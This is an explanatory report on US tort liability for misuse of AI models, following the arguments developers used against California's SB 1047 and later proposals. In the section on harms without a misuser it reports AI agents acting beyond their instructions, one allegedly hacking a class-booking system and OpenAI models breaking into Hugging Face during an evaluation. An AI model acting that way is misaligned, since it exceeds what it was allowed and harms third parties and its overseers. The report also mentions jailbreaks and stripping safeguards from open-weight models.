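# AI developers' opposition to liability for misuse of their models

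## Who can be made to pay today when someone misuses an AI model?

When someone deliberately uses an AI model to commit fraud, break into a network or injure someone, the victim might seek damages from that person, from the developer that trained the model, or from both. Many developers and their trade groups argue that only the person who misused the model should be liable. They made this argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, and have made versions of it against later proposals. Their opponents reply that a company should share liability if it could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it at reasonable cost, but didn't.

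Both sides are arguing about changes to existing law. The United States has no general statute on who pays for AI harms, so most claims fall under tort law, the largely judge-made rules by which injured people sue for compensation. Each state has its own version. Judges developed those rules in cases about cars, firearms, explosives and much else, and have only begun to apply them to AI.

### The chain from developer to user

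A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) often reaches users through several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other developers train these models. A deployer then builds a model into its own product, such as a coding assistant, and may add standing instructions or further training (fine-tuning). A cloud company may run the computers, and the user types the request.

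What the developer can still do at that point depends on how it released the model. Most frontier developers keep control of their models' weights (the trained parameters) and offer access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. This control allows the developer to log use, screen for suspicious requests, verify users' identities and cut off accounts, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up all of these abilities. Anyone can download the weights, a person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the model.

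Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for help breaking into a hospital's network. A small software firm, the deployer, owns the assistant and pays a developer for access to the frontier model behind it. The model finds a weak point and writes the malicious code. The attack shuts the hospital down for six days, surgeons cancel operations, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. Whom can the hospital and the patient's family sue, and on what grounds?

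### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a shop that leaves a spill on the floor all morning has to pay a customer who slips on it and is hurt. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* lists four elements that a plaintiff has to prove in an AI case: the defendant had a duty to take reasonable precautions, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff was injured, and the breach caused the injury. The defendant can contest each of these. To prove causation, the plaintiff has to show both that the breach made a difference to the outcome and that the outcome was reasonably foreseeable.

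Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. In an example from Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a neighbor has to pay when his dog slips through the fence and damages a car. US courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, thought frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they noted that courts seldom add to the list of such activities and typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession.

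Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, including those with defective designs or missing warnings. If a ladder's rung snaps under a normal load, the ladder's maker pays. Because juries usually judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, much of this law is close to negligence, although lawyers often call it strict. The two can differ in who has to prove what. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, a plaintiff who shows that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff would have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

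Product liability is also limited to products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. It doesn't apply if a thief steals a model's weights from a developer's servers, or if a developer's own staff run an unreleased model that does damage. In those cases, a victim has to sue for negligence instead.

### When someone else commits the crime

A developer facing the hospital's claim would blame the attacker. Under tort law's long-standing doctrine of superseding cause, a court can treat a later act, such as a third party's crime, as ending the earlier party's responsibility. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an older article in the *Texas Law Review*, found companies behaving as though the doctrine covered them completely. After a driver relying on Tesla's Autopilot died in a 2016 crash, Tesla pointed to the driver's own negligence as the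 more immediate cause. Some commentators thought instead that the doctrine would give AI developers no protection.

Courts mostly take a position between those, based on whether the misuse was foreseeable. As van der Merwe and colleagues describe the modern trend, a defendant is not liable for a third party's misuse that it could not have foreseen. If the misuse was a foreseeable crime, the defendant may still be liable, especially when the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, a landlord who never repairs the lock on the street door may share liability for a burglary. Section 449 of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US law that judges often follow, states this rule. Florida's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2008, when it held that an organization that possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

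Even when misuse is foreseeable, a judge can decide that a whole class of defendants owes no duty, usually because liability would burden an ordinary and useful trade. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have a valid license, even though dealers can foresee that some buyers will drive badly. Gun manufacturers have had similar protection in only some states. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect rulings on AI to be similarly uneven. They add that developers will struggle to call serious misuse unforeseeable, since many have publicly warned of it.

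### What the hospital would have to prove

The hospital has a simple legal case against the user, because breaking into a network is a deliberate wrong and the hospital doesn't have to prove a lack of reasonable care. But the attacker may be anonymous or abroad, and is probably judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay anything close to the cost of a six-day closure. That gives the hospital a strong reason to look for other defendants, such as the model's developer. The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that in St. Clair v. xAI, a 2026 suit over sexualized fake images, the plaintiff sued only the chatbot's developer and none of the users who had typed the prompts.

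The deployer's liability depends on its own choices. The software firm may have switched off a filter that the developer supplied, or ignored repeated alerts about the account. The hospital would have to show that a reasonable firm would have acted otherwise and that the attack would then have failed. It could hold the deployer liable more easily under product liability law, because that law covers every commercial seller in the chain of distribution, not only the manufacturer. But the hospital would first have to persuade a court that the assistant is a product and was defective.

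Against the developer, all four elements of negligence are open to dispute.

- **Duty.** People generally owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The developer would ask for an exception like the car dealer's, on the ground that a model useful to millions of programmers will inevitably help a few criminals. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to narrow the duty in many misuse cases, but calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible.
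- **Breach.** The hospital would ask whether the developer tested the model for hacking ability, and whether its safeguards matched those of its competitors. Courts treat a departure from an industry's usual safety practice as strong evidence of carelessness.
- **Causation.** The hospital needs to show that the attacker used this model, which the developer's API logs may confirm. It then needs to show that the missing safeguard would have stopped the attack. If the attacker would have managed just as well with a rival's model, the developer's lapse changed nothing.
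- **Damage.** The patient's death is plainly an injury that negligence law covers. The hospital's lost income is less secure, because courts allow recovery for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Its lawyers would try to prove physical damage to equipment or other property.

Causation looks like the hardest of these to prove, though judges sometimes ease it. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that a jury may infer that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident. A hospital with strong evidence of carelessness could therefore get its case to a jury even if its evidence of causation was weaker.

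Suppose instead that the attacker downloaded an open-weight model and trained away its refusals. There would be no deployer to sue and no usage logs, so the hospital might never learn which model wrote the code. If it did, it could not argue that the developer failed to monitor the attacker's account, because there was no account. It would have to argue that the developer acted unreasonably by publishing the weights of a model this capable of hacking, knowing how easily people strip out safeguards. The developer could respond that openness has benefits, including independent safety research and better tools for defenders, and a jury would have to weigh them. If the developer released the weights without a commercial motive, product liability almost certainly would not apply.

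Anyone other than the attacker who altered the model is also a possible defendant. European lawyers have analyzed this case further. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company which substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. They think the original provider is generally not liable for risks that come solely from how someone else applies the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. They suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can test whether the fault existed before the changes. In the hospital's case, a base model that refused the attacker's request would point toward whoever altered it. But this would not fully answer an American negligence claim that the developer was careless to release a model whose refusals were so easy to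 remove.

### Harms without a misuser

The hospital's case fits the developers' argument well because someone other than the developer committed a crime by deliberately misusing the model. Two other kinds of harm fit the argument much less well.

Some lawsuits concern harm to the user. By August 2026 OpenAI faced about a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, and in several the person who died was the user. In those cases a developer can dispute what caused a suicide, or say that the user ignored its warnings, but it can't blame a third party for misusing the model. Some cases are harder to classify. In one, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed a man's delusions about his mother until he killed her and himself. He committed a crime against someone else, but by their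 account he had not set out to use the model to commit one.

The other is harm that a model does without being told to. Axios reports a minor case from Australia, where a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". No outside user had asked for the attack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

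When no human has misused the model, a defendant might blame the model itself. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the word "rogue" for this reason. They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behavior and neglect how managers designed and ran the system may end up building the company's defense for it. California has already barred part of that defense with AB 316, a 2025 statute that prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

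### Damages after harm and rules before it

Liability begins when someone has suffered harm and sues, but regulation can apply earlier. A legislature may require safety tests or a license before release, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks the rules even if nobody has been harmed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, regulate frontier developers by requiring them to disclose how they guard against severe misuse. A company can consistently support such rules and oppose liability, or the reverse.

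Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance alone does not usually protect a company. If SB 53 required a precaution and the developer skipped it, the hospital's claim would be much stronger. A legislature can, however, decide that compliance protects the company from liability.

### What US courts have settled

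As of late 2026, courts have settled little. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. No authoritative ruling defines how far a developer's duty extends to crimes that other people commit with its model. A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises that question. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The parties were still arguing the point in October. Developers may also raise free-speech defenses and Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content.

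Courts also haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, though opinion has shifted toward treating software as one. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the few courts to consider the question had mostly said software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida held that a chatbot was a product in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's suicide. A Missouri appeals court said the same of the Lyft app. But the Garcia ruling came early in the case, which the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and it binds no other court.

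Strict liability for misuse looks unlikely without new legislation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general strict liability rule would make the developer pay for the theft, which virtually all courts would reject. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August 2026 that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs like the hospital would have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has barely begun to agree on what careful practice is.

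## Why do developers say that the misuser, not the model builder, should pay?

The argument for making only the misuser pay has several parts, and different people have supplied them. Some of its best-known advocates don't train frontier models. Andrew Ng is an AI researcher who runs an investment fund, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that backs AI startups. Others speak for developers more directly, such as Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024, and several trade groups. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

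1. **A model is a general-purpose tool.** In Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the comparison is with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.
2. **The developer cannot foresee or control what people do with it.** The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to liability for "actions beyond their control".
3. **The criminal chose the harm.** Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and doesn't dictate how to make hammers.
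4. **No accepted standard defines "safe enough".** Ng complained of "unclear requirements" in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024).
5. **Liability would end open-weight release.** "Without open-source AI, there is no AI start-up ecosystem," LeCun warned, as quoted by The Nation (2024).
6. **The public would lose benefits that developers cannot charge for.** Developers would respond to lawsuits by withholding useful features, and other people would bear most of that loss.

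a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes a "rebuttable presumption" under which courts would start by assuming that users are liable for whatever they prompted a model to produce. The developer would pay only if responsibility clearly lay with it, for example because it had intentionally designed a product for wrongdoing. Ng appears to go further. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 post by Ng as an example of the view that developers should bear no liability for misuse of a base model.

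### A general-purpose tool

Ng argues that if motor manufacturers had to pay for every harmful use of a motor, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* gives a computing example. In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy took down the websites of Yahoo, eBay and Amazon, causing damage estimated at up to $1.2 billion. He used a personal computer, but nobody thought prosecutors should go after Microsoft.

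Existing law supports Ng up to a point. Courts have refused to hold the maker of a sound component liable when another company builds it into a defective product. One reason, according to Ramakrishnan, is that no supplier could insure against the risks of every product that might contain its part. But this rule doesn't protect a component that is itself defective. A motor maker can't build a motor that stops turning when someone puts it in a bomb, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to write ransomware. The hospital in the earlier example could therefore accept that a coding model is a general-purpose component and still argue that this one lacked a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have included.

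A model may also contribute more to a crime than a motor or a PC does. MafiaBoy's computer ran the software he gave it, while a frontier model can both find the weak point in a network and write the software to exploit it. This difference matters most when the user couldn't have done either.

Ng proposes regulating applications, meaning products built for particular customers, rather than the underlying technology. This would help a developer that only supplies models to other companies. It would help OpenAI less when someone misuses ChatGPT, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the application.

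### Foresight and control

Ng writes in TIME that a provider cannot guarantee that nobody will use its technology for "nefarious purposes". Misuse is harder to foresee for a frontier model than for a model that only reads medical scans. Ramakrishnan agrees and sees this as a reason to limit developers' liability.

But developers have themselves identified a few dangers. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, leading companies promised to test their models for misuse, including whether a model makes weapons easier to develop. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, cited such promises against the bill's opponents. In a report carried by the NZ Herald, he said that the heads of Meta, Google and OpenAI had all volunteered to test, and that testing was what the bill would require. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that without safeguards people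 could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage, so it would be hard to call a cyberattack on a hospital unforeseeable.

a16z worries that this reasoning punishes careful companies, and asks lawmakers not to increase a developer's liability because it tried to anticipate harmful uses. Negligence law meets part of this concern, because it asks what a reasonable company would have known. A developer that skipped the tests can't rely on its own ignorance. Ramakrishnan still expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing unfamiliar risks, and wants regulation for that reason.

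How much control a developer has depends mainly on whether it hosts the model. A developer that hosts its model can screen requests, cut off accounts, and strengthen the safeguards for everyone after an attack succeeds. Companies also limit access to the most dangerous abilities. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had a less capable model answer questions on some sensitive topics. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced identity checks for people who wanted to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work.

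These measures can fail. Ng noted in 2024 that people regularly "jailbreak" hosted models, using tricks to get past their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the best-protected ones took longer to break. This evidence is a good reason not to require a guarantee of safety, which negligence law doesn't require anyway.

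With an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor or recall the copies, so it has to prevent misuse before release. It can test the model, remove dangerous material from the training data, give trusted researchers early access, or decide not to publish. Its tests may miss something, because people often discover how to get the most out of a model only after it is public. Ng's premise is therefore nearly correct about everything after an open-weight release, but it doesn't cover the release itself, which the developer fully controls.

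### The criminal's choice

Most people would agree that someone who uses a model to rob a bank is more to blame than the company that trained it. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds an economic argument in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*. The article criticizes a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when users broke securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. Economists often want liability to fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Solowey argues that a brokerage with its own compliance team can prevent violations more cheaply than a developer, and that even an individual can buy legal advice on one planned trade for less than a developer would spend preparing for every possible violation.

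This works for users who want to obey the law, but not well for the hospital's attacker, who could easily have avoided the harm and chose to cause it. If the threat of punishment doesn't stop him, it matters who else could easily have prevented the harm. For a hosted model, that may well be the developer. a16z concedes that developers are better placed than users to make a model's design safer, but it objects that the changes would go too far, because a provider that wanted to bring the risk close to zero might refuse whole categories of legitimate requests.

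Tort law can also hold several parties responsible for the same injury, so blaming the criminal doesn't require excusing everyone else. Because the misuser often can't pay, the amount a victim recovers depends heavily on how a court divides the damages. Suppose a jury values the hospital's loss at $10 million and finds the attacker 90% at fault and the developer 10%. Under "several" liability, the developer pays $1 million and the hospital bears whatever it can't collect from the attacker. Under "joint and several" liability, the hospital can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which may then try to recover $9 million from the attacker.

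States differ on which rule they use, and a16z wants several liability in AI cases. Several liability would address much of Solowey's complaint that victims will sue the richest company and make it pay for other people's crimes. But it would also make a careless developer pay something, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the misuser should pay.

### No settled standard of safety

Ng and other critics of SB 1047 said that developers couldn't tell what the bill required of them. The same complaint applies to negligence law, because a jury decides after the harm whether the developer acted reasonably. a16z adds that a vague duty helps plaintiffs with weak cases get past the first stage of a lawsuit, after which the cost of defending it rises. This would be harder on a startup without its own lawyers than on Google.

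Scholars replied in the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that existing tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care. If so, defeating a bill doesn't remove the uncertainty. Courts have also applied negligence law to new technologies before their makers agreed on good practice. They can compare a developer's precautions with its own published promises as well as with what competitors do.

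a16z also endorses a standard of its own. It wants plaintiffs who challenge a product's design to show that a safer alternative existed and that its benefits outweighed its costs. That would be a demanding test for the hospital. But it shows that a court could judge a model's safeguards without waiting for an official definition of "safe enough".

Some supporters of liability see the lack of a standard as a reason for strict liability. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that because nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems, their developers should be strictly liable for the harm they cause. Strict liability removes the need to define reasonable care, but it brings back the problem of making a developer pay for crimes that no sensible precaution would have stopped.

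### Open-weight release

Developers object to liability for open-weight models because they lose control of a model once they release its weights. A company that is liable for what strangers do with its model, but can't supervise them, can reduce its risk only by releasing models more cautiously or not at all. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance asked the legislature to limit developers' obligations to situations they control. It predicted that without that limit, liability for downstream uses would make open release "unviable". The alliance's members include Meta and IBM, which have both published models.

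Open release has benefits. When the alliance wrote its statement, people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and published over 600 models derived from it. Small companies can build on such models without paying to train their own. Researchers who study a model's internal workings usually need its weights, not just API access. Ramakrishnan adds that open release may also keep a few large companies from controlling the technology.

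The liability rule would determine how much of this is put at risk. Strict liability for every downstream crime would probably stop any company with money to lose from openly releasing the most capable models. Under negligence, a court would weigh the benefits of publishing a particular model against its dangers. A developer that published a model no more dangerous than those already available would have a strong defense on causation. The hard cases would be models that gave criminals a new and serious ability. Some supporters of liability would be content to see fewer of those published. The Institute for Law & AI commentary, for example, objects to giving China and other rivals free access to some of the most powerful American systems.

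LeCun doesn't distinguish between these rules in his warning. He could still prove partly right under a negligence rule, because a company may not want a jury to decide whether a release was reasonable.

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan makes the most careful version of this last argument, but he directs it at strict liability and supports liability for negligence. He argues that a developer receives only part of the value its model creates, so if it must pay for all of the harm, it will refuse to do some things that are worth doing.

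For example, suppose that answering a certain kind of question about medicine doses is worth an average of $100 to the public, while occasional misuse causes an average of $20 in harm. The public gains $80 per answer. But if the developer earns $5 per answer and has to pay for the harm, it loses $15, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court should find that answering was reasonable, so the developer has no reason to stop.

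An old reply to this comes from Powell v. Fall, an English case from 1880, in which the court said that if the profits from using a dangerous machine can't cover the damage it does, the machine should be suppressed. Some modern economists and lawyers prefer to keep strict liability and have the government subsidize technologies with wide public benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change whether a developer answers any particular question. In the example, a developer with a $1 billion grant would still lose $15 by answering. The subsidy would have to reward that kind of answer, and a government would need a great deal of expertise to set thousands of such payments.

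Evidence from other industries suggests that liability can reduce supply. Ramakrishnan thinks it has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) cites a study that found handgun production rose after Congress protected gun companies from lawsuits in 2005.

The argument is weaker against negligence liability. A perfectly informed court would make developers pay only if they had skipped a precaution that was worth its cost. But real courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive, so developers would still be somewhat too cautious. Judges can reduce this problem by ruling early that a developer owed no duty or clearly behaved reasonably.

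### Guns, platforms and internet providers

Defendants in other industries have made similar arguments, and the Supreme Court recently ruled for them in three cases. All three concerned secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for helping or encouraging another's wrong. The Court did not decide in any of them whether a company had been negligent, meaning careless in its own conduct.

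The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected at the time that people and companies are generally liable for their own negligence "even if others are liable as well", and said that no other industry had such protection. The act makes exceptions, including for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims used that exception to challenge Remington's marketing, and settled for $73 million in 2022.

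Mexico tried to use the same exception, arguing that gun manufacturers had helped dealers sell illegally to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected its complaint in 2025. Justice Kagan reasoned that an ordinary merchant doesn't become liable for crimes merely by knowing that some customers will commit them (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico had also complained that the companies hadn't made their serial numbers impossible for criminals to remove, but the Court replied that this failure didn't make them accomplices.

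A gun, like a model, is a lawful product that works as intended when a criminal misuses it. But the manufacturers in Mexico's case sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico couldn't show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The developer of a hosted model often deals with the user directly. An open-weight developer knows as little about its users as a gun manufacturer does, but its model reaches them without a licensed dealer or a background check. Most importantly, gun companies needed an act of Congress to escape negligence suits, and Congress has passed no such act for AI developers.

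**Platforms.** In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It reasoned that the companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users, and that their algorithms had recommended its videos like any others. The family also could not identify a duty requiring such companies to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the services for illegal ends.

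The developer of a hosted model could similarly argue that it sells to everyone on the same terms and doesn't want any of its users to commit crimes. But a model writes a new answer to the criminal's request, whereas the platforms carried material that ISIS had made. The Court also observed that the platforms did little to screen posts before they appeared. Developers design their models to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, so they would find it harder to claim to be passive.

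**Internet providers.** Record companies won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after being told they were repeatedly downloading music illegally. In March 2026 the Supreme Court overturned it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowing about the infringement isn't enough.

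Of the three cases, this one favors developers the most, since Cox knew which accounts were involved and could have closed them. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make copyright suits over AI users' infringements harder to win. But the ruling interprets copyright law and doesn't cover a hospital's claim for negligence. An internet connection is also further from the wrongdoing than a model is, since Cox carried the stolen songs but had no part in making them.

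### Bars and opioid distributors

Plaintiffs have better comparisons, such as the liability of bars. In most states, someone injured by a drunk driver can sue the bar that kept serving the driver when he was visibly drunk. The bartender didn't intend the crash, but could see the danger and refuse the next drink. The developer of a hosted model is in a similar position if it sees an account repeatedly asking for help with break-ins and keeps answering. The comparison is weaker when the user hides his purpose, for example by claiming to be a security researcher, because a drunk customer usually looks drunk. A drunk driver is also usually careless, whereas a misuser means to do harm, so the developer has a better argument than the bar that the misuser alone is to blame.

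California, where most American frontier developers are based, largely rejects this kind of claim against bars. A 1978 statute treats drinking the alcohol, rather than serving it, as the cause of the injury, with an exception for sellers who serve obviously drunk minors. The legislature adopted the misuser argument for one industry and could do the same for AI.

Opioid distributors had more information about their customers than gun manufacturers did. Cabell County and the city of Huntington in West Virginia sued three distributors over their pill shipments. The companies allegedly "knew or should have known" that the quantities exceeded any legitimate demand, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024). Newsday puts the total at 81 million pills in the county over eight years. The distributors won at trial in 2022. JURIST's *Federal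 appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) reports that the appeals court revived the claim in October 2025 and sent it back to the trial court. The two governments want $2.5 billion for treatment and prevention.

Most opioid suits nationwide were settled, for a total that could exceed $50 billion, though results at trial were mixed. The plaintiffs relied mainly on public nuisance, a claim that a defendant has damaged something the whole community shares, such as public health.

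When a developer hosts its model, its usage logs, like a drug distributor's order book, can show a pattern that no honest customer would produce. But federal rules required distributors to watch for suspicious orders, while developers mostly write their own rules. Huge shipments of pills are also easier to notice than one dangerous conversation among millions of harmless ones.

A supplier can be convicted even under the strict test for accomplices. In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), which Justice Kagan contrasted with the platforms' case, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It offered him discounts on his largest orders, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction. An AI developer would be comparable only if it courted a known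 criminal's business in a similar way.

### Where the argument holds

The premises fare differently for the two kinds of release.

| Premise | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tool | True, but the developer also decides what the tool refuses to do | True, and closer to Ng's motor, because users can rebuild it |
| No foresight or control | Weak for the dangers that developers test for | Mostly right after release, wrong about the decision to release |
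| The criminal chose the harm | A reason to put most of the blame on the criminal | The same |
| No standard of safety | A reason for clearer rules, and weaker where competitors use similar safeguards | Stronger, because there is less agreement on when a model is too dangerous to publish |
| End of open release | Does not apply | Likely under strict liability, uncertain under negligence |
| Lost public benefits | Strong against strict liability, weaker against negligence | Stronger still, because a developer that gives its model away keeps little of the benefit |

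The strength of the argument also depends on the size of the harm, and it is strongest for ordinary crimes such as email scams. Many models can write a convincing email, so one developer's safeguards make little difference, and a filter strict enough to stop every scammer would block many honest users.

The argument that the misuser should pay is much weaker for catastrophic misuse. Developers specifically test whether their models can help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so they can't call these uses unforeseeable. Very few people have a legitimate need for detailed help in making a pathogen more dangerous, and the public loses little if models refuse everyone else. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, but a developer that hosts its model can use identity checks to serve defenders without serving everyone. Even a16z accepts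 in its guide that special liability rules may be appropriate where the damage could extend to all of society.

An open-weight developer can't run those checks, recall its model or watch its users. Those limits are a reason to require more care before it publishes a model that could substantially help someone planning mass killing.

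## How did companies use the argument against California's SB 1047?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate approved it 32–1 in May, both houses passed the final version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Developers, investors and trade groups wrote to lawmakers to oppose the bill or ask for changes. The trade groups argued most openly that whoever misuses a model should be liable instead of its developer. The largest AI companies also raised other objections, and OpenAI's letter did not mention misuse. Anthropic asked the legislature to make developers share liability. Wiener rewrote parts of the bill in August, so some of the letters concern provisions that were not in the final version.

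### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered very few models. It applied to a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Newsday reported in July 2024 that no existing model had cost that much.

The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

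- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

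The bill's definition covered harm that a model "materially enabled" as well as harm it caused, so it included misuse, such as a terrorist attack carried out with a model's help. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible if its model repeated a public textbook.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

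The bill listed four factors, none of them conclusive, for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: how good its protocol was, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A jury in an ordinary negligence case would look at much the same evidence.

Only California's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these safety rules. Victims would have gained no new right to sue, but they would have kept their existing claims under other laws. The attorney general could have sought damages, a court order, and a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The civil penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat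 to public safety. The bill would also have voided any contract clause, including in terms of service, that passed a developer's liability on to its customers.

The attack on the hospital in the earlier example would not have been a critical harm, because it caused one death and a six-day closure, far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general could still have sought a penalty if the developer had broken the bill's rules and the violation had caused the patient's death. The hospital would still have had to sue for negligence.

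The bill assigned responsibility for an altered model according to how much computing and money went into altering it. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model, with all of a developer's duties. Below that threshold, the altered copy was a "derivative", and the original developer had to plan for people removing the model's safeguards and take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk. One loosely drafted clause could be read to cover fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left out the cheapest and most common alterations. But the bill's other provisions make little sense on that reading.

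### How the text changed

The first versions of the bill required much more of developers than the final text. In March, it required a "positive safety determination" before training began. The California Chamber of Commerce led an industry coalition opposing that requirement (CalChamber, 2024). By June the requirement was gone, and a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the June version in detail. That version differs from the final text in several ways that matter for liability.

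| | Summer 2024, before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Possible even if nobody had been harmed | Only after harm, or if a violation posed an imminent threat |
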